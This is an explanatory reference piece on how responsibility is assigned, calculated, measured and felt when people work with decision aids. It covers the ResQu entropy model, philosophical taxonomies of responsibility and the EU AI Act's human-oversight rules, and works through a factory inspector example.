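# Measuring the responsibility people are assigned, carry and feel when they work with automated systems

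## What responsibility means when a person works with a machine

People on flight decks and in control rooms, hospitals and factories make decisions using *decision aids*, automated systems that classify a case or recommend an action before a human makes the final choice. The human usually answers for the result, even when the machine largely determined it. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have tried to establish how much of the result is due to the human, how responsible the human feels, and how responsible other people think the human is. Their answers often differ, partly because "responsible" means several things.

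The differences are easy to see in the example of a factory inspector who examines items one at a time and accepts or rejects each. A light beside the item turns red if a machine classifies it as defective and green if the machine classifies it as intact. Both the inspector and the machine make mistakes. One afternoon the light is green, the inspector presses Accept, and a customer receives a defective part.

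Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran this task in a laboratory with 60 students as inspectors. The items were rectangles on a screen. Defective ones were longer on average, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so even careful inspection left some doubt. The better of the two machines gave a red light for 87% of defective items and a green light for the other 13%. Since 40% of items were defective, about 9% of the items with a green light were defective.

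### Five questions about one bad part

The inspector's *assigned responsibility* consists of the duties he must answer for under a job description, procedure, contract or law. If his contract makes him answerable for every part that leaves the line, he has full assigned responsibility for the bad part, whatever colour the light was.

*Causal responsibility* is the share of a result that is due to the person and not to the machine. *Theoretical responsibility* is the share that a perfectly rational inspector would have, given the same eyesight, the same machine and full knowledge of how often each errs. Douer and Meyer calculate it with their Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model, set out in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). For an inspector with poor eyesight and a good machine, theoretical responsibility is 12%. This means,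 roughly, that anyone who knows the colour of the light can predict most of what the perfectly rational inspector will do.

*Measured responsibility* is the same share, computed from a real person's choices. The students who inspected poorly on their own but had a good machine averaged 46%, almost four times the ideal figure.

*Felt responsibility* is how responsible a person feels, which researchers usually measure by asking them. *Attributed responsibility* is how responsible others, such as the person's manager, the customer, a jury or the public, judge them to be.

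Both causal figures are averages over many items, so neither is the inspector's share in the one part that reached the customer. A figure of 12% describes how an inspector and a machine work together over a long run. An accident report that used it to say "the inspector was 12% to blame" would be misreading it.

### The older distinctions

Philosophers of law distinguished several senses of "responsibility" long before anyone tried to measure it. The standard starting point is a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which Karin Boxer reproduces and analyzes in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers because that was his job, which Hart calls role-responsibility. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. Doctors thought he was sane and therefore responsible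 for his actions, which Hart calls capacity-responsibility. A court then found him criminally responsible, which is legal liability, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths. The captain always insisted that the winter storms were responsible. This is a proper use of the causal sense, which can apply to a storm even though a storm has no duties and no court can punish it.

Much the same is true of the machine behind the red and green light. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to artificial intelligence. On this account, a machine can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have moral or legal duties or be liable for anything.

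Assigned responsibility is Hart's role-responsibility. Hart meant fairly extensive duties that need attention over a long period. If an officer orders a soldier to pick up one piece of litter, nobody would normally call that one of the soldier's responsibilities. By that test, the inspector's responsibility is to keep defective parts from customers, and pressing a button for a particular item is a task within it. An employer may have assigned only the task, even if everyone later talks as if it had assigned the whole responsibility.

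Theoretical and measured responsibility are both forms of causal responsibility, but Porter and colleagues treat causation as all or nothing. An actor is causally responsible for an event if he was *a* cause of it, meaning a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for it. The ResQu figure comes in degrees, and it measures only how far the person's choices depart from what the machine's output already determines. An inspector who copies the light every time has a measured responsibility of zero, but he is still a cause of the bad part leaving the factory, because it would have stayed there if he hadn't pressed Accept.

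Capacity-responsibility, which concerns understanding, reasoning and self-control, has no counterpart among the five. Anyone measuring the inspector's responsibility assumes he has these abilities. His eyesight is used to calculate the theoretical share, but poor eyesight does not reduce his capacity-responsibility.

Felt and attributed responsibility are not on Hart's list either, because they are opinions about the kinds of responsibility it names. An inspector who calls himself responsible for the defective part may mean that catching it was his job, that his choice made the difference, or that he deserves blame.

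Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, extends the list to six concepts and works out how they depend on one another. She adds outcome-responsibility, which a person has for something that has already happened, and derives it from causal and role-responsibility together. Causation alone is not enough to establish it, because every event has too many causes. The bad part reached the customer because of the inspector, but also because of the worn tool that made it, the engineer who set the machine's threshold and the driver who delivered it. A person's duties justify singling that person out from the other causes. A manager who holds the inspector responsible is typically making this kind of judgement, and can get it wrong by looking at the job description without checking whether the inspector helped cause the outcome.

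Vincent also adds responsibility as a virtue. Her earlier article, *Responsibility* (2009), separates it from capacity with the example of an eight-year-old who reliably does her chores but lacks an adult's judgement, and her seventeen-year-old brother, who has the judgement but doesn't use it. The distinction matters when interpreting ratings of felt responsibility. A conscientious inspector might well report feeling responsible for parts on which he had almost no influence, and his rating would then reflect his character as much as his situation.

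Philosophers also sort these concepts by whether they concern what someone is supposed to take care of (forward-looking) or what someone has done (backward-looking). The five quantities divide as follows.

| Quantity | Older concept | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Role-responsibility | Forward |
| Theoretical | Causal responsibility, as an expected share | Forward |
| Measured | Causal responsibility, as an observed share | Back |
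| Felt | None: the person's own opinion about any of the others | Either |
| Attributed | None: other people's opinion, often about outcome-responsibility or liability | Mostly back |

Researchers do not entirely agree on how to classify kinds of responsibility. Vincent counts liability as forward-looking, while Porter and colleagues count it as backward-looking because it arises only once a harm has occurred.

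### Why none of the five settles moral responsibility

An investigator who had all five answers would still not know whether the inspector deserves blame. Porter and colleagues give a fairly standard list of conditions for blame. The person must have been a cause of the event and must have been able, in practice, to choose otherwise (the control condition). He must also not have acted in ignorance, and must have been in a position to foresee the consequences (the knowledge condition). These three conditions make the event attributable to him. To deserve blame, he must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect of one another.

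The inspector was a cause. Unless a supervisor had forbidden him to overrule the light, he also had control in the ordinary sense, because he could have pressed Reject. His knowledge is harder to judge. If the factory had told him the machine's error rates, he knew that about 9 in 100 items with a green light are bad, but he could not know this was one of them. If the part also looked fine, a careful person in his place would have accepted it too, and it is hard to see what he did wrong. The contract that makes him answerable for every part does not change this, although it may well decide who pays.

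His causal share does not show whether he was negligent either. The inspector who copies the light every time has a share of zero, however sharp his eye is. If it is sharp, he has neglected a duty he could have carried out, but if it is weak and the machine is good, copying the light is close to the best he can do.

People's opinions about responsibility, whether their own or someone else's, follow the conditions for moral responsibility only loosely. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone and choose an action whenever it got into trouble, while a support system limited them to six, four, two or one of the actions. Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible for a crash than all the others did. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt that they knew less. These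 results fit the philosophical conditions, but participants with six options felt no more responsible than those with two. The last flight was also going to crash whatever anyone chose, so participants with a choice had no more power to prevent that crash than those without one. The participants were not trained operators and nothing real was at stake, which may have affected how strongly they felt. A rating of felt responsibility is evidence of how a person sees the situation and cannot replace an analysis of it.

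### Matthias's responsibility gap and the mismatch studied here

Much of the literature on responsibility and machines goes back to a different problem, the responsibility gap, which Matthias (2004) first named in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, so it is just to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts, could freely form a decision and had suitable alternatives. On this view, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, because she can predict its behaviour and use it accordingly. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

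The rule fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adjusts its own settings to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed itself in ways nobody could have predicted. Matthias argues that a growing class of such cases falls into a responsibility gap, in which no one has enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible.

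Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, list several philosophers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, and mention Nyholm's proposal that a supervisor can answer for a machine much as for a human subordinate. Other writers have described additional gaps, which arise when nobody can explain a machine's decision or when designers and users do not recognise their duties.

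In the inspector's factory, by contrast, the contract names the person responsible. But the responsibility assigned to him may not match what he contributes or what he feels. Matthias considers a similar arrangement in a footnote to another of his examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. Matthias calls this the "trivial solution" and sets it aside because the system was meant for places with no expert at hand. Appointing the inspector puts this solution into practice. It formally closes Matthias's gap but leaves open whether the inspector can do what the appointment assumes.

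Douer and Meyer give three reasons why he may not be able to. He may lack authority, for instance if he must answer for defects but may not overrule a green light. He may have the authority but be unable to use it well, because he cannot tell how the machine arrives at its classifications. Or he may have both authority and understanding and still change very little, because his eye is so much weaker than the machine that his interventions hardly shift the odds. In each case the law may treat him as fully responsible. (Douer and Meyer call the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between human and machine a "responsibility gap" too. Their use of the phrase is not Matthias's, and readers who move between the two literatures should expect confusion.)

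### What a mismatch can do

The most familiar harm is unfairly blaming the person nearest the machine for a failure that others largely caused. Observers can also blame that person too little. Kneer and Christen point to studies in which people readily blame robots, so a careless inspector could escape blame because observers put it on the machine.

Users make the same error when they blame themselves. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of the risks that arise when people and AI work together, cites research in which operators took a disproportionate part of the blame for failures but spread the credit for successes across the team. An inspector whose theoretical share of responsibility is 12%, but who lies awake over every returned part, blames himself more than his influence on the results justifies.

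A user who feels too little responsibility may become careless. The same taxonomy describes people who increasingly leave decisions to the algorithm under time pressure and uncertainty, and decision-makers who use a seemingly objective recommendation to distance themselves from the choice. It draws these tendencies from other work and does not say how common they are. The danger is greatest where the user has a real contribution to make. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, an ideal inspector with good eyesight and a poor machine had an 87% share of the responsibility, and an inspector who stopped looking would lose most of the available accuracy.

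There is direct evidence of the opposite fault, needless interference. Students who were poor at telling good items from bad but had an accurate machine overruled its light too often, which made their results worse. Their measured share of responsibility was 46%, where 12% would have been ideal. Douer and Meyer express accuracy as *detection sensitivity*, the distance in standard deviations between good and bad items as they appear to a person or a machine. The machine alone had a sensitivity of 2.3, and the students working with it reached 2.0, so they would have caught more bad parts for the same number of false rejections by following the machine without looking at the rectangles. The experiment does not establish that a sense of duty made them interfere, since too little trust in the machine would produce the same pattern.

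## Establishing what the person has been assigned

An assignment exists before the first item reaches the inspector, so anyone with access to the right documents can look it up. Comparing it with a measured share of responsibility is harder. For that comparison, the analyst should write a record that covers one kind of decision, such as accepting or rejecting a part. The record needs four entries: the duty, the decision it covers, the person or body the worker answers to, and the penalty for failing.

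### What to take from each document

Duties come from job descriptions, operating procedures, contracts and the law. For the factory inspector, the documents might yield these entries:

| Source | Duty | Decision it covers | Answers to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job description | Maintain the quality of outgoing parts | None in particular | Line manager | Poor appraisal |
| Operating procedure | Look at the part and the light, then accept or reject | Each accept-or-reject choice | Shift supervisor | Warning, retraining |
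| Contract | Answer for every part that leaves the line | All choices, including other people's | Employer | Lost bonus, dismissal |
| Law | Usually the manufacturer's duty, not the inspector's | Selling the part | Customer, court | Damages, which the manufacturer pays |

The inspector has done his job under the procedure if he looked properly, even when a bad part gets through, but he has failed under the contract whenever one does. French lawyers call the first duty an obligation of means and the second an obligation of result. The record should state which kind of obligation it contains.

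The ResQu figures concern accept-or-reject choices, so the procedure is the natural source to compare them with. The contract also holds the inspector responsible for worn tools and badly set machines, so an analyst who wants to use it must first narrow it to the inspector's own choices.

If two documents conflict, the record should include both, with their dates and a note of which prevails. It should also include spoken orders, because a supervisor who tells inspectors never to hold up the line has changed their assignment in practice, even if nobody wrote it down. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies required to document who oversees an AI system often produce only an organisational chart. Such a chart shows who reports to whom, but not which decisions a person may overrule.

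### The control check

A written duty does not show that the person could carry it out. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on AI programs that write software, Jarmak (2026) proposes testing every accountable role for authority, time, tools and access to information. The same test works for the inspector.

Using the inspector's own login, not an administrator's, the tester should first check whether he can press Reject under a green light without asking permission, and whether the part then leaves the line. The tester should also try every way a rejected part could still go out. One of Jarmak's own systems failed this test. It had a queue to hold certain commands until a person approved them, but some components were missing and scripts could bypass it.

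To assess access to information, the tester lists what the person can see when choosing. The inspector needs to see the part and to know how often the machine errs. If he saw only the light, he would have no grounds for disagreeing with it, however much authority he had.

The time available to a person runs from when they have the evidence in front of them until stepping in would no longer change anything. The tester compares this time with how long a careful check takes. If a production line allows two seconds per part and measuring a part takes five, the inspector fails the time test, even if he passes all the others.

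The means to act include a working Reject button, a gauge, and someone to call when the machine drifts. A few rules explicitly pair duties with the means to carry them out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a code for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Each company must assign four responsibilities for severe risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people it assigns them to appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

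The four results should not be added up. An inspector who has everything except time cannot intervene at all, but a total would show him as three-quarters in control. Jarmak sees two coherent ways to respond to a failed check. The employer can give the role what it lacks, or move the responsibility to someone who already has what is missing. Until the employer does either, the assignment stands, and the record should read "full duty, no time to act" rather than show a reduced duty.

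Jarmak adds interviews in which users, operators and managers explain who they think could have stopped a given action. The tester then compares their answers with what the system allows. Jarmak also reports a related scheme by Sterz and colleagues (2024) which, unlike a test of permissions, covers whether the person can decide without a forced default or an unmanageable queue, and whether they intend to do the checking.

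The check has little evidence behind it, as Jarmak acknowledges. It rests mainly on a conceptual paper about human control and one interview study, and it has no agreed pass mark. It is better treated as a list of sensible questions than as a validated instrument.

### Duty without authority, and authority without effect

A person who has the duty but not the authority is in a *responsibility-authority double bind*. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American regulators encouraged nuclear utilities to write detailed procedures, and the managers of one plant ordered staff to follow every procedure exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so workers were at fault whether they departed from a procedure or followed a bad one and got a bad result. They coped by quietly doing what their managers wanted rather than what the managers had ordered.

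A decision aid can create the same bind without any such order. Some early diagnostic programs asked the operator for data and then announced a diagnosis, but the operator remained responsible for it. He was wrong if he followed bad advice, rejected good advice, or rightly doubted the advice but couldn't find a better answer in time.

The control check should catch both cases, but it will miss a person who has every power and still has little influence on the results. Douer and Meyer explain that this can happen because an employer grants authority in advance, while a person's influence also depends on how often the machine happens to err and how often the person could tell.

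With the better of the two machines, the inspector may overrule any green light, but only about 9 in 100 of those overrides would remove a bad part, and with poor eyesight he can't reliably tell which. Giving him more authority would not help. His record would show a full duty and four passes on the control check, but his theoretical share of the responsibility would still be 12%.

### Two duties in law

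The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Its high-risk category includes systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and safety components of some regulated products. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

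All of these obligations fall on organisations. Article 14 requires the provider to make an override possible but does not oblige the overseer to use it. The overseer's personal duty begins when the deployer assigns it, so an analyst has to find the deployer's written instruction as well as the statute. Under *Article 99*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). Any sanction against the overseer comes from the employer or from other law.

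*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises this division of duties. It argues that the Act's focus on providers does too little to address design and context as causes of over-reliance, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. An inspector could confirm from records that a company held a training session, but it is much harder to show that an overseer was alert at a particular time.

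Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same amendment probably leaves the factory inspector outside the Act, because AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An inspector of brake parts might therefore have a statutory role, while an inspector of decorative trim would have only the role set by his contract and procedure.

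In *partial driving automation*, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Since 2016, an amendment has allowed assistance systems that meet international vehicle standards or that the driver can override or switch off. The driver therefore keeps this duty in full while the car does most of the driving, whether or not the public would blame the driver for a crash.

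| | Overseer under the AI Act | Driver under partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Help prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and rights | Keep the vehicle under control |
| Decision covered | Use of the system's output, as the deployer defines it | Every manoeuvre |
| Answers to | The deployer | Police, courts, people harmed |
| Penalty | Set by the employer; the Act's fine falls on the deployer | Set by national law |
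| Authority | Override and stop | Steer, brake, switch off |
| Information | Limits of the system, help with interpretation | The road, but often not the car's next move |
| Time | No figure | No figure in the Convention |
| Means | Stop button or similar, "necessary support" | Wheel and pedals |

Neither duty includes a minimum time to act. A court could read one into the requirement that people oversee the system "effectively", but an analyst has to measure it. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, so a driver who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and react travels about 56 metres before they can influence what the car does, even though they have full authority over it.

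Drivers may also misunderstand the duty. Suryana and colleagues (2025), whose study Jarmak summarises, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. They found that the car did not always do what users expected and that users did not consistently follow the operating rules. Such interviews can identify misunderstandings but cannot establish how common they are among drivers in general.

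### Rules that require a human but no amount

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Suppose a program scores loan applications and a bank officer signs each refusal. The restriction applies only if the officer has no real part in the decision. Any real part means the decision is not based solely on the program, whether the officer's share is 5% or 95%.

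To prevent abuse of this rule, guidance from European data-protection authorities requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The guidance and the ruling make a token signature less useful to the bank, but neither sets a minimum for what the officer must contribute. A list of outcomes wouldn't show the officer's contribution either, because an officer who read every file and agreed with the system each time would leave the same list as one who agreed without opening any.

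The AI Act uses the same construction. Under Article 26, police may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded biometric data. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification by requiring two competent people to verify each match separately, with exceptions for some policing and border work. It does not specify how much each person must contribute. American weapons policy, which Douer and Meyer quote, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying which levels are appropriate.

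A rule of this kind can also demand something people cannot do. Green (2022), cited by Jarmak, compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people were generally unable to perform the oversight the policies prescribed.

### Putting a number on a duty

An assignment is a rule, so it has no natural percentage. Douer and Meyer quantify theoretical, measured and subjective responsibility, but they define role responsibility only in words. Under the doctrine of comparative responsibility, courts divide fault by percentage after an accident, using evidence of how each party behaved. Finding an inspector 30% at fault does not mean that he had 30% of a duty beforehand.

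The simplest way around the problem is to score the assignment as 100% if the person answers for the decision and 0% if not. This score stays close to the documents, and two readers will usually agree on it. But it handles shared duties badly. If two people must both verify a biometric match, each would score 100%, or 50% if the analyst splits the assignment, and neither figure has a basis in the law. Subtracting a measured share from the score can also mislead. The students with poor eyesight and a good machine had a measured share of 46%, which is 54 points below an assignment of 100%, but the 100 is a convention, so the gap adds no information to the 46. And if everyone in a study has the same assignment, the assignment cannot correlate with any other measure.

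Another way is to ask the organisation what percentage of the responsibility lies with the operator. The answer can reflect shared duties and unwritten understandings, but it is also a manager's opinion, so it is hard to distinguish from attributed responsibility. A company that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to give the operator a high figure. An analyst who uses this method should ask several people separately, before any accident, to divide 100 points among everyone involved, including the machine's supplier, and should give the spread of their answers as much weight as the average.

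Experts can instead code the documents, for example from 0 (no duty) to 3 (solely accountable). This allows for degrees of responsibility and leaves a record that others can check, but the codes only rank responsibility, so a 2 can't be read as 67%. Coders also miss whatever nobody wrote down, such as the nuclear workers' unofficial methods.

Agreement between coders can also look better than it is. Suppose two coders mark whether each of 100 clauses makes the operator answerable. Both say yes to 85 and no to 5, and they disagree on the other 10, with each coder saying yes to five of those. They agree on 90% of the clauses, but because each said yes to 90 clauses, chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is mediocre. Jarmak uses the same counts to warn people who grade software,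 and adds that even perfect agreement would not show that the graders were right.

For most purposes, the all-or-nothing record is the safest choice, provided the analyst treats it as a category and records the control check with it. The inspector's entry would then read: "Answers for each accept-or-reject choice; may overrule the light; sees the part and knows the error rates; has two seconds to decide but needs five."

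## Calculating the share an ideal user would contribute

How much an ideal inspector would contribute depends on how well he sees, how good the machine is, how common defects are and how serious each kind of mistake is. The ResQu model uses these factors to calculate his share as a percentage, which measures how poorly the colour of the light predicts his choice.

### Entropy and the ResQu formula

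*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who bets on heads will usually win, and a coin with two heads has none. If something has two possible results, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and a lamp shows heads or tails, but the lamp is wrong one time in ten. Before looking at the lamp, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. If the lamp shows heads, the coin is heads with a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits. The same amount remains if the lamp shows tails. The conditional entropy is the average uncertainty remaining after each reading, weighted by how often that reading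 occurs. Here it is 0.47 bits, or 47% of the original uncertainty.

The ResQu model treats the inspector's choice as the coin and the machine's light as the lamp. If X is the choice and Y is the light, the inspector's share is

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share is 0% if the light fully determines what the user will do, and 100% if the light doesn't help predict it. The share equals one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard statistic, so an analyst can often calculate it with ordinary statistical software.

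Anyone working from a table of counts will probably expand the numerator. By the chain rule, the joint entropy H(X,Y) equals H(Y) + H(X|Y), so the numerator is H(X,Y) − H(Y). Douer and Meyer print this correctly in their 2018 paper, but their 2019 paper has H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty about the light once the choice is known. The error is easy to miss in the 12% case, where both formulas give 12% because the inspector rejects about as many items as the machine does. In a case discussed below, the correct answer is 73% but the misprinted formula gives 48%. The published predictions match the correct formula.

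The full model also covers machines that can act without the human's consent, such as a car that brakes by itself. X then stands for the action finally carried out, and Y for everything the machine sensed, inferred and selected. With a decision aid, the human always makes the final decision, so the short formula is enough.

### Where the ideal inspector draws the line

To use the formula, an analyst needs to know how often an ideal inspector would reject items under each light. Douer and Meyer calculate this using signal detection theory, which describes how a person or machine tells apart two kinds of cases that look partly alike.

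Suppose item lengths are measured in standard deviations, with zero halfway between the average intact item and the average defective one. For an inspector with a detection sensitivity (d′) of 1, the two averages lie at −0.5 and +0.5, and the two groups' lengths overlap heavily. With a d′ of 2.3, the averages lie at −1.15 and +1.15, and the lengths overlap much less.

The inspector picks a cutoff length and rejects anything longer. The *response criterion* (β) measures the strength of the evidence at the cutoff, which is how many times more likely that length is among defective items than among intact ones. The cutoff equals ln β / d′.

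The best criterion depends on how common defects are and on what each outcome is worth. In the experiment, inspectors gained 1 point for each correct choice, lost 1 for rejecting an intact item and lost 2 for accepting a defective one. The formula for the best criterion is

β = (chance of intact / chance of defective) × (correct acceptance − false rejection) / (correct rejection − missed defect)

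With 40% of items defective and no light, this gives (0.6 / 0.4) × (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1, so the cutoff is zero. Defects are rarer than intact items, which favors accepting, but missing a defect carries a larger penalty than rejecting an intact item, and the two effects cancel out.

The light changes the chance that an item is defective, and so changes the best criterion. With the better machine, 82% of items that get a red light are defective, which lowers the criterion to about 0.14. Only 9% of items that get a green light are defective, which raises the criterion to about 7. For an inspector with poor eyesight (d′ = 1), the cutoffs are −1.95 after a red light and +1.95 after a green one. He should accept an item after a red light only if it is much shorter than the average intact item, and reject one after a green light only if it is much longer than the average defective item. An inspector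 with good eyesight (d′ = 2.3) can rely on less extreme lengths, with cutoffs of about −0.85 and +0.85.

### The 12% case step by step

The better machine has a d′ of 2.3 and a criterion of 1, so it gives a red light for 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones. Douer and Meyer publish these rates, the cutoffs and the final share. The steps in between follow from their formulas:

| | Red light | Green light |
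|---|---|---|
| Share of all items | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Defective items among them | 82.3% | 8.7% |
| Ideal cutoff with poor eyesight | −1.95 | +1.95 |
| Defective items he rejects | 99.3% | 7.4% |
| Intact items he rejects | 92.6% | 0.7% |
| All items he rejects | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| Uncertainty left about his choice | 0.136 bits | 0.100 bits |

The sixth row is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by how many of the items are defective. The last row is the entropy of the sixth.

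Weighting the last row by how often each light appears gives H(X|Y) = 0.425 × 0.136 + 0.575 × 0.100, or about 0.12 bits. He rejects 42.4% of items across both lights, so H(X) is about 0.98 bits and the ratio of H(X|Y) to H(X) is 12%.

He would overrule only about 16 lights in every 1,000, not 12% of them, and would be right in about 9 of those cases. Entropy rises steeply when an event goes from impossible to rare, so a few departures from the light produce a sizeable share. His help reduces mistakes only from 12.5 to 12.2 per 100 items, so the 12% doesn't measure how much he improves the results either.

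### Other combinations of inspector and machine

| | Poor machine (d′ = 1) | Good machine (d′ = 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor eyesight (d′ = 1) | 69% | 12% |
| Good eyesight (d′ = 2.3) | 87% | 47% |

The ideal share rises with the inspector's eyesight and falls as the machine improves. It also varies among evenly matched pairs, depending on how good both are. If both are poor, the share can be 69%, because the light hardly changes the odds and the inspector has to rely mostly on what he sees. If both are good, it can be 47%, because the light is accurate enough to be useful to him.

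In another example, where 20% of cases were targets, Douer and Meyer found that the human share fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the human, and was close to zero when it was three times as sensitive. An analyst can therefore get a useful range for the human share from a rough comparison of the two sensitivities.

An accurate machine can also be set to reflect priorities that differ from the user's. In their second experiment, Douer and Meyer kept the machine's sensitivity at 2.3 but lowered its criterion from 1 to 0.03. The machine then showed a red light unless an item looked at least 33 times more likely to be intact than defective. It missed almost no defects but also showed red for 65% of intact items.

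For an inspector with poor eyesight, this raises the ideal share from 12% to 73%. He should now accept practically all items with a green light, because 99% of them are intact. But about four items in five get a red light, and only 51% of those are defective. For these items he is in almost the same position as he would be with no machine, so he has to look at each one, and he rejects about 65% of them. His choice after a red light has an entropy of 0.93 bits. Averaged over both lights, the entropy is 0.73 bits, out of a total of almost exactly 1 bit.

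The higher share comes with worse inspection. The best combined sensitivity that he and the machine can reach falls from 2.3 to 1.4. An employer could thus multiply the inspector's share by six just by setting the machine badly, which is a good reason not to treat a high share as a goal in itself. (If the inspector's eye is much better than the machine, its criterion makes little difference, because he should mostly ignore it anyway.)

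### What the formula counts as a contribution

The table below tests the measure on inspectors who work with the good machine and whose contribution is obvious. The two shares for ideal use are Douer and Meyer's predictions, and the other figures are this reference's calculations.

| Inspector | Share | Wrong decisions per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the light | 0% | 12.5 |
| Poor eyesight, ideal use of the light | 12% | 12.2 |
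| Good eyesight, ideal use of the light | 47% | 6.8 |
| Copies the light, but presses the wrong button for a random tenth of items | 47% | 20.0 |
| Never makes a mistake | 55% | 0 |
| Good eyesight, ignores the light | 77% | 12.5 |
| Presses at random | 100% | 50.0 |

The man who presses at random scores 100%, because his choices are unrelated to the light and knowing its colour does nothing to reduce the uncertainty about them. The formula does not distinguish between departures from the light that come from looking carefully and those that come from not looking at all. The clumsy copier gets the same 47% as a skilled inspector who makes a third as many mistakes.

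This flaw does not affect theoretical responsibility, because an ideal inspector never presses at random and goes against the light only when the item gives him a reason to. It becomes serious when an analyst applies the same formula to real choices. For example, the students' measured share of 46% does not show how much came from judgement and how much from noise.

The inspector who ignores the light has the opposite problem. His share is 77% rather than 100%, even though he never uses the machine. He and the machine both respond to whether the item is defective, so they often agree, and the light partly predicts his choice without affecting it. The share is even lower, at 55%, for the inspector who never makes a mistake, although he would do exactly as well without the machine.

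Douer and Meyer offer a proof that the share approaches 100% when the human is far more sensitive than the machine, but the result holds only if the machine's sensitivity falls towards zero. The proof assumes that such a person's choices become independent of the light, which happens only if the light is uninformative.

Douer and Meyer therefore use "unique contribution" narrowly, to mean the part of the inspector's choices that the machine's light could not have predicted. Where the two agree, the machine gets the credit, even if the inspector reached the same choice independently. The figure describes a statistical association, and it can be read as causal responsibility only if we know that the inspector used the light. The share is undefined for an inspector who presses Accept every time, because his choices have zero entropy and the formula divides zero by zero.

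A measure for AI-assisted writing instead counts random variation as part of the machine's contribution. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how improbable a text is for a given language model, and how much of that improbability disappears once the human's prompt is known. The part that disappears is the human share, and the rest is the machine's share. As expected, the human share fell when the human supplied a summary instead of a full draft, and fell again when they supplied only a title. Human judges agreed with the measure's ranking in 96% of 1,500 pairs, although the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores.

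A similar measure for the inspector would be how much of the uncertainty about his choice disappears once we know what he saw. The man who presses at random would score zero. But someone who copies the light would get some undeserved credit, because the light and the length of the item are both correlated with defects. The analyst would also need a record of what the inspector saw, which is available in a laboratory but usually not in a factory.

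### Conditions that must hold

The formula assumes that the system is *stationary* (its probabilities stay the same over time) and *ergodic* (one long run is typical of the others). The probabilities can change as inspectors learn or get tired, suppliers change and machines receive updates. If an inspector ignores the light in his first week and copies it in his second, a share calculated from both weeks together won't accurately describe either week. Douer and Meyer suggest limiting the calculation to stable periods, or repeating it over time to see whether the figure settles.

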